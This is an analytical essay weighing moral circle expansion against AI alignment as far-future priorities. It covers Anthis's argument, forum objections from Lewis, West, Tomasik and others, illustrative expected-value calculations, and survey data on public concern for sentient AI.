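It is also unclear how much of this work counts as moral circle expansion. In a November 2025 exchange under the fundraising post *Join 2000+ people donating through the ECF* (2025), one participant worried that the field mostly recruits people to study whether AIs are conscious and how to improve their welfare in the short term, which the participant thought did almost nothing to affect which minds a civilization eventually creates across the universe. Derek Shiller, another participant, found the distinction "kind of odd". I think both views have some merit. People need some idea of which systems can suffer before they can protect them, but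 knowing that a system suffers doesn't make anyone care. Longview has moved somewhat toward the question of caring. In *New round of digital minds funding opportunities at Longview* (2026), it expressed more interest than the year before in how society should respond to AI systems that may have moral status.

Less funding doesn't always mean that extra work does more good. Anthis noted that a talented alignment researcher could easily find a job, but the path for someone researching moral circle expansion was much less clear. He thought alignment mainly lacked talented people and moral circle expansion mainly lacked money. Coefficient similarly reports that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them. The argument from neglectedness is therefore stronger for a donor than for a machine learning researcher choosing a career.

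### What a percentage point is worth

Anthis doesn't combine these considerations into a single estimate. The numbers below are invented, but they show what the choice depends on.

Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving. If it survives, there is a 30% chance of a future with a narrow moral circle, worth −1, and a 70% chance of a future with a wide one, worth +1. Extinction is worth 0. The expected value is

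0.8 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.32.

Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.004 to the expected value. Lowering the chance of a narrow circle by one point adds 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016, because each point moves probability from a future worth −1 to one worth +1. The second change is therefore worth four times as much as the first, and extinction work is the better choice only if the same resources gain more than four times as many points.

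The ratio is sensitive to the assumptions. Each row after the first changes one of them.

| Assumption | One point more survival | One point less narrowness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.004 | 0.016 | 4 |
| Narrow circle has a 10% chance | 0.008 | 0.016 | 2 |
| Narrow-circle future is worth 0 | 0.007 | 0.008 | 1.1 |
| Narrow-circle future is worth −2 | 0.001 | 0.024 | 24 |
| Survival has a 20% chance | 0.004 | 0.004 | 1 |
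| Failed alignment leaves a future worth −1 | 0.014 | 0.016 | 1.1 |

Moral circle expansion has a large advantage when the future's expected value is close to zero, as Anthis believes. The advantage nearly vanishes if failed alignment would produce a terrible future instead of an empty one. It vanishes completely for someone who thinks we have only a 20% chance of surviving, because expanding the moral circle does no good if we go extinct.

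The example doesn't account for how much effort a percentage point takes. Anthis thinks technical research is easier than social change, but he doesn't say by how much, and nobody has measured the effort needed for a percentage point of either kind. With a ratio of 4, which kind of work is the better choice depends on whether social change is twice as hard or ten times as hard.

### Competing to spread values

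Like Christiano, one commenter worried about a zero-sum contest, because people with other values could make Anthis's argument too. If lock-in is approaching, Christians could say it is vital to keep the universe from filling with sinners who will go to hell. Libertarians could say the same about violations of property rights, and nationalists about people who don't respect the flag. The commenter thought preventing extinction was different but couldn't say exactly why.

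Anthis basically agreed with the objection that moral circle expansion mostly competes with other values, while work on extinction mostly competes in technology. But he said that moral circle expansion competes only with other views about who belongs in the circle, which is much narrower. Extinction work has opponents too, including some environmentalists and antinatalists, who think it is wrong to bring new beings into existence. He also thought the objection matters mainly when the two sides can make a deal, as when Democrats and Republicans agree not to donate to their respective campaigns.

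Someone else replied that moral circle expansion had a decisive advantage because none of the rival groups was trying to influence AI researchers. This doesn't answer the objection about what happens if everyone reasons this way, since the advantage would last only until the other groups started doing the same.

Anthis's reply is better, but the contest over the moral circle may be fiercer than he suggests. The original commenter mentioned abortion, where people disagree bitterly about whether a fetus deserves moral consideration. Digital minds could become just as divisive, and Anthis's own view of consciousness makes this more likely, because he doubts that there is any fact of the matter about which beings are conscious. Mike Johnson warned in the thread that without such a fact, we are heading for a contentious future of incompatible moral circles, with no shared principles to settle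 the disputes.

Still, the objection doesn't rule out moral circle expansion. Few people want suffering in digital minds for its own sake, and most religious or political goals are compatible with treating them well. The objection does give advocates a reason to prefer methods that people with other values could accept, such as research and open argument.

### Bias

Anthis discusses bias at length because he thinks intuition drives most of the disagreement. Someone could lean toward alignment on every consideration he raises and be hard to refute, and so could someone who always leaned toward moral circle expansion. Since the arguments settle so little, it makes sense to ask where people's intuitions come from.

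Anthis lists traits that might bias people toward each cause, many of them in pairs. Eating animal products might make someone favor alignment, while being vegan might make them favor moral circle expansion. A science fiction fan may have dreamed of being the hero who saves the world, and a fan of books about social movements may have dreamed of leading one. Other pairs contrast technical with social interests, happy with unhappy people, and people with little experience of extreme suffering with those who have a lot.

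Anthis thinks effective altruists are considerably more biased toward alignment than toward moral circle expansion, though people who already work on animal issues may be more biased toward moral circle expansion. He suggests that readers be more skeptical of whichever cause their traits bias them toward.

The commenter brb243 objected that the list makes assumptions about people who work on alignment. When another user asked whether there was a better way to discuss bias, brb243 asked how that user defined bias and what standard they would use to identify it. brb243 thought an assessment of bias should identify harmful actions that people mistakenly think are good, and shouldn't try to change which causes people prefer. A different commenter particularly liked the discussion, though they admitted that some readers might find it a bit ad hominem. They thought the attraction of abstract puzzles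 could well distort effective altruists' priorities.

A trait can influence someone's view without making it less accurate. A person who has experienced extreme suffering may be biased toward pessimism, or may know better than others how bad suffering can be. Some traits are also legitimate reasons to choose a career. Being good at mathematics makes a person more useful in alignment, though it doesn't make alignment more important.

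But brb243's alternative is too restrictive. If people choose causes mostly by intuition, that choice is where bias could do the most damage. The lists are useful for making people reconsider views their backgrounds would have predicted, but they can't show which cause is better. Anthis's judgment that the biases toward alignment are stronger is itself an intuition.

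## Whether an aligned AI would protect every sentient being

Advocates today can help the digital minds of the far future only if they change what people value, those values shape an advanced AI, and the AI shapes the civilization that follows. Most of the debate under Anthis's post concerned the second step. If an AI that does what its designers want would end up protecting every sentient being anyway, nobody needs to widen the designers' moral circle first.

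### Lewis's first objection

Lewis thought a wider moral circle would make the crucial difference in relatively few cases. It may not be necessary, because designers who ignore animals might still build an AI that learns values without copying their mistakes. It may also not be sufficient, because designers who care about every sentient being could still be selfish, unreflective, or naive about cooperation or population ethics, and even designers without these faults could end up in an arms race or make a technical error.

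He agreed that, other things being equal, less speciesist designers would build a better AI. But he wrote that ranking the designers' speciesism alongside AI safety research in general implies a doctrine of "AI immaculate conception", in which only people free from sin can create an AI that makes no serious moral errors.

Widening the moral circle of an AI's designers can still be worth doing even if it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good result. Let a be the chance that civilization ends up with a wide moral circle if the designers start with a narrow one, and b the chance if they start with a wide one. Widening the designers' circle then raises the chance of a good result by b − a. Lewis's two points mean that a is above zero and b is below one, which doesn't settle how large b − a is.

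Anthis's case depends heavily on the size of the gap between a and b. In the earlier example with an 80% chance of survival, lowering the chance of a narrow-circle future by one percentage point was worth four times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. If a is 50% and b is 70%, advocates have to raise the chance of wide-circle designers by five points to lower the chance of a narrow-circle future by one. Raising the chance of wide-circle designers by one point is then worth only 0.8 times as much as raising the chance of survival by one point. The gap would have to exceed 25 points for it to be worth more.

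The "immaculate conception" charge seems unfair, because alignment alone wouldn't protect every sentient being either. A perfectly obedient AI could still use suffering programs to run an asteroid mine. Lewis, who used the phrase, reached a milder conclusion. He thought moral circle expansion belonged in an ideal portfolio of work on the far future, but as a "fairly junior member" compared with AI safety. Anthis replied that he had little to add on this point beyond the post.

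### Designers who are merely indifferent

Ben West, another commenter, also struggled to see how the designers' narrow circle would survive in an aligned AI. He thought three things had to be true:

1. Good arguments could persuade the designers to expand their moral circle.
2. The designers nevertheless don't want anyone to persuade them.
3. The AI follows this wish not to be persuaded.

West could imagine a religious person wanting to keep believing in the Bible even if arguments could change their mind. He found it much less plausible that someone would want to protect their view of the moral circle in this way. He and Anthis had already discussed the question by email without reaching agreement.

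Anthis thought the second condition was ambiguous. He thought most designers would say no if asked whether their current views about which beings matter were wrong. He considered it very uncertain whether, without advocacy, they would give an AI values that lead to a circle wide enough for insects and small, strange digital minds. He didn't expect designers to oppose a wider circle, but indifference would be enough to leave those beings out.

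West and Anthis seem to have had different AIs in mind. An AI that acts on its designers' present wishes will share their indifference to some sentient beings, but one that acts on what they would want after hearing the best arguments might not.

A later commenter found a reason to side with Anthis in *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. By the commenter's account, Russell wants AI to satisfy human preferences, and he thinks this represents animals well enough because the AI will value them as much as humans do. Such an AI learns partly from human feedback, but animals can't easily give feedback, and developers have little incentive to do the extra work of finding out what animals prefer. The commenter pointed out that a plan to build an AI that cared only about people in Western countries would cause an outcry and probably fail, while leaving out animals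 doesn't cause one.

If that is right, public attitudes matter even if advocates persuade no designers, because they determine what designers can leave out without causing a scandal. Public attitudes could also shape an AI through the feedback used to train it. A company might write concern for animals into its principles, then train its AI on the judgments of people who rarely think about animals. Reading the principles wouldn't reveal the problem, so someone would have to test what the AI does when protecting an animal would disadvantage its user.

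### Where reflection ends

The best-known proposal for an AI that would do more than follow people's present wishes is coherent extrapolated volition, from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roughly, the AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought longer and were more like the people they wish to be. It would then act where those improved wishes agree.

Anthis doubted that this or any similar reflection process would reliably lead to a wide moral circle, because the result could depend heavily on the values people hold at the start. People would have to use those values to decide whose wishes the AI extrapolates. If they include only humans, the AI will consider what humans would think of digital minds but not what the digital minds want. They would also have to decide which changes of mind count as learning and which count as corruption.

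Lukas, a commenter from the Foundational Research Institute, which studied risks of astronomical suffering, thought designers faced an unavoidable tradeoff. Reflection might lead to a moral circle so wide that most people find it extremely counterintuitive. The designers could let the AI act on that result, overriding goals that many people wanted to keep, or prevent it from doing so, limiting where reflection can go. Lukas thought people miss this tradeoff because they believe in "genuinely free and open-ended deliberation". Anthis said he basically deferred to Lukas, Tomasik and their colleagues on this.

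Tomasik pointed out that he and Yudkowsky hold nearly opposite positions on how many beings matter morally, even though they seem to share the same view of what consciousness is and have both thought about it in depth. He suspected that people who think more about philosophy tend to move further from common sense, and that their starting views strongly affect their conclusions. The example shows that long thought and a shared theory of consciousness don't guarantee agreement, though two people are too few to predict where a whole civilization's reflection would end.

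Christiano was more optimistic, and in his 2013 essay he expected human values to converge with reflection, partly because they don't vary much to begin with. Anthis objected that Christiano had not specifically considered concern for all sentient beings, which might be less likely to emerge than values that help people cooperate. A civilization has practical reasons to respect those who can bargain or retaliate, but a sentient mining program may be unable to do either.

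The disagreement also depends on whether moral facts exist independently of what anyone thinks. If they do, and careful reflection can reveal them, starting values matter less and Lewis and West have the better case. Anthis thinks our descendants are unlikely to find such facts, and he doubts he would care much about them if they did.

William_S, another commenter, proposed working on the reflection process directly. He thought any process that fails to reach a wide moral circle has a serious bug, and he much preferred a process whose result didn't depend on whether advocates had succeeded beforehand. A better process could also correct many other philosophical mistakes, including several of the faults on Lewis's list.

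William_S's proposal is probably the best alternative anyone offered in the thread, but it doesn't fully replace advocacy. Engineers will treat a narrow moral circle as a bug only if they already think the circle should be wide, so the proposal still requires somebody to care about the excluded beings in advance. It may require far fewer such people than changing public opinion would, which is a large advantage if time is short.

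One commenter doubted that philosophical reflection would have much influence compared with ordinary political and economic forces. If so, improving the reflection process would do little good, optimists would have less reason to rely on it, and the values of whoever holds power would matter more.

### Whether a minority could buy protection

Another objection is that it might not matter much if many people never care about digital minds. A commenter argued that better technology makes it easier for people with different values to trade. If a significant minority cares about animals or digital minds, other groups can treat those beings well without giving up much and get something they want in return. The future might then be reasonably good whether 10% of people have a wide moral circle or 100% do.

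The commenter acknowledged that people rarely make such bargains today, but thought that keeping control of advanced AI would take so much foresight that any group able to do it could probably settle its disagreements about values too. Some alignment methods rely on people to keep the AI's training on track at every stage. It would be odd for people to take such care and then give the AI their first guess about what matters, without consulting anyone else.

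The commenter acknowledged weak points in the argument. Tomasik had argued that a very small group might hold power when general AI arrives, and its members might not be especially thoughtful. It might also be technically easier to align an AI with narrow values than to leave room for reflection, in which case moral circle expansion could make a real difference.

Tomasik replied that 10% and 100% support could lead to quite different policies, depending on how much protection costs and how strongly the minority feels. He added that the relevant comparison for stranger beings might be between 1% and 10%.

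A rough calculation supports him. Suppose that a tenth of the population cares about digital minds, owns a tenth of the wealth and will spend half of it on protecting them. This group can compensate everyone else for losing up to about 5.6% of their wealth. If the group is only a hundredth of the population, with a hundredth of the wealth, the limit falls to about 0.5%. If a ban on suffering in the workforce cost everyone else 3% of their wealth, the larger group could afford to compensate them in full, while the smaller group could cover only about a sixth of the loss.

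So the trade argument gives advocates a reason to stop once they have persuaded a substantial minority, but it also implies that the first supporters are more valuable. However, a group known to trade for the safety of digital minds is a good target for extortion, and threats to create suffering are among the dangers that worry Anthis most.

### The risk of a circle that is too wide

Successful advocacy for moral circle expansion among AI developers might also increase the risk to humanity. One commenter warned that if advocates persuaded AI researchers to build an AI that gave equal weight to the preferences of every human and every chicken, the chickens' preferences would carry more total weight because chickens outnumber humans.

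Other animals far outnumber humans. Anthis and Paez count about 8 billion humans, over 100 billion domestic animals (mostly chickens and fish), and perhaps more than a quintillion insects and other tiny wild animals. Digital minds could make the imbalance worse, since a program that can copy itself could increase its share of any total.

However, a being can be in the moral circle and still get less weight than a human. Anthis and Paez claim only that sentience is enough for a being to matter to a significant degree, and they accept that some readers will give more weight to beings with more complex minds. They also recognize that over-expansion can do harm, because a community that shares limited resources with beings that turn out not to matter wrongs the members who had a real claim to them. They suggest weighing each moral theory by how likely it is to be right, and remembering that societies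 have wrongly excluded groups far more often than they have wrongly included them.

That record is a good guide for chickens but a weaker one for software, because the groups that past societies excluded were people and animals, whose capacity to suffer is now hard to doubt. Nobody knows how many computer programs can suffer, and if companies can copy them by the billion, including them by mistake could waste a lot of resources. The commenter's warning is best read as an objection to simply adding up preferences. Adding them up would also cause trouble in an AI that counted only humans and their digital copies.

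### Farmed animals or digital minds

In his second objection, Lewis accepted the goal but questioned the method. He said that if the goal is to prevent AI dystopias, it would be surprising if the best approach were the same farmed animal advocacy that people had chosen because it helps animals now. He argued that work on global poverty and climate change also widens moral circles, and perhaps work for pets does too. If the goal is specifically for AI developers not to be speciesist, then "Start a petting zoo at Deepmind" looks like a better plan than abolishing factory farming. Lewis said he would welcome it if the Sentience Institute moved toward work quite different from ordinary animal advocacy.

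Anthis defended farmed animal advocacy by arguing that it is more neglected than the other causes Lewis mentioned. He also argued that it is more like the futures he fears, in which society largely ignores vast numbers of sentient beings. He worried much less about small, entertaining AIs that people keep as companions. He thought the petting zoo, or any similar direct approach to developers, would probably cause a backlash, and he doubted that advocates could move AI researchers far from the views of their friends and the rest of society.

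Anthis took digital-mind advocacy more seriously as an alternative. He and his co-founder had considered focusing the Sentience Institute on digital sentience but decided against it, largely because a new organization would struggle to win support for such an unfamiliar cause. Farmed animal advocacy had momentum, helped by excitement about meat grown without slaughter, and Anthis thought his institute should stay with it "at least for the next year or two".

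Another commenter asked why Anthis's criteria didn't favor working on wild animal suffering, since wild animals outnumber farmed animals and their suffering is more neglected. Anthis answered that he didn't expect most future suffering to come from nature. When the commenter saulius suggested that people might spread ecosystems to other planets, Anthis agreed that this was a serious possibility but thought digital suffering would probably be much larger. He said that for anyone who wanted a very neglected cause, advocacy for digital minds was better than advocacy for wild animals in almost every respect.

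By the same reasoning, it also beats farmed animal advocacy on neglectedness and on similarity to the future victims. Farmed animal advocacy does better only on traction. There is also some tension with a footnote to his post, where he found it fairly compelling that advocates should concentrate on narrow points of influence, such as the people who will make decisions about AI. He concluded that advocates should therefore give digital sentience more attention than they otherwise would.

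His defense therefore depends on concern for chickens carrying over to computer programs. Anthis and Paez later called farmed animals a possible "gateway" to concern for future beings, and gathered evidence that concern does spread. William Wilberforce, who campaigned against the slave trade, also helped found Britain's main animal protection society. Psychologists have found that people who favor hierarchy among human groups also tend to show more prejudice against animals.

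This evidence shows that the same people often hold both kinds of concern, but not that persuading someone to care about chickens makes them care about software. A generally compassionate person might care about both from the start. *The hidden complexities of "moral circles"*, an essay written mostly in 2022, warns that greater concern for one group may do little for another.

### What later research adds

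By 2021, Anthis had moved somewhat closer to Lewis. He and Paez recommended starting moral circle expansion with the global poor and future generations affected by climate change, as well as with animals. They also thought it particularly important that the people making decisions about general AI consider all sentient beings, and they described technical AI research as another promising way to prevent astronomical suffering.

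The 2022 essay agrees that the attitudes of future decision-makers matter most. People in the far future will probably know much more than we do about which beings suffer and will have more power to help, so what they do will depend mainly on whether they care. But the essay doubts that today's AI developers will have an outsized influence and shares Anthis's worry that targeting them could backfire. It suggests, at most, slightly more friendly outreach on behalf of animals in the places where developers live.

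It also has a useful reply to the claim that changing values will erase any progress. Suppose that society's concern for animals moves up or down at random each year. If advocates raise its starting level by k, its expected level is k higher in every later year, for a total expected gain of t × k over t years. The head start is therefore valuable on average even if it doesn't always last. The argument fails if concern drifts back toward some natural level, and its conclusion can reverse if strong concern sometimes turns into hostility.

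The Sentience Institute turned to digital minds roughly when Anthis had said it would. Its AI, Morality, and Sentience survey has repeatedly questioned nationally representative samples of US adults since 2021. According to *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), moral concern for AI was already high and rose between 2021 and 2023, and people came to expect sentient AI sooner. This is evidence against Anthis's original worry that the subject was too strange for the public to take seriously.

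But the same survey found that people increasingly saw AI as a threat and increasingly supported bans on sentience-related technologies. Respondents may want to protect sentient AI, to protect themselves from it, or both. An effective ban would serve either purpose, since sentient AI that is never built can't suffer. Support was mixed for policies on how people should treat sentient AI once it exists.

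Surveys also measure the moral circle people report, which Anthis and Paez distinguish from the one people's choices imply. About 87% of US adults agree that farmed animals can feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, yet the share who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at around 5–6% since 1999. An AI that learned from what Americans say about animals could treat chickens very differently from one that learned from what they buy.
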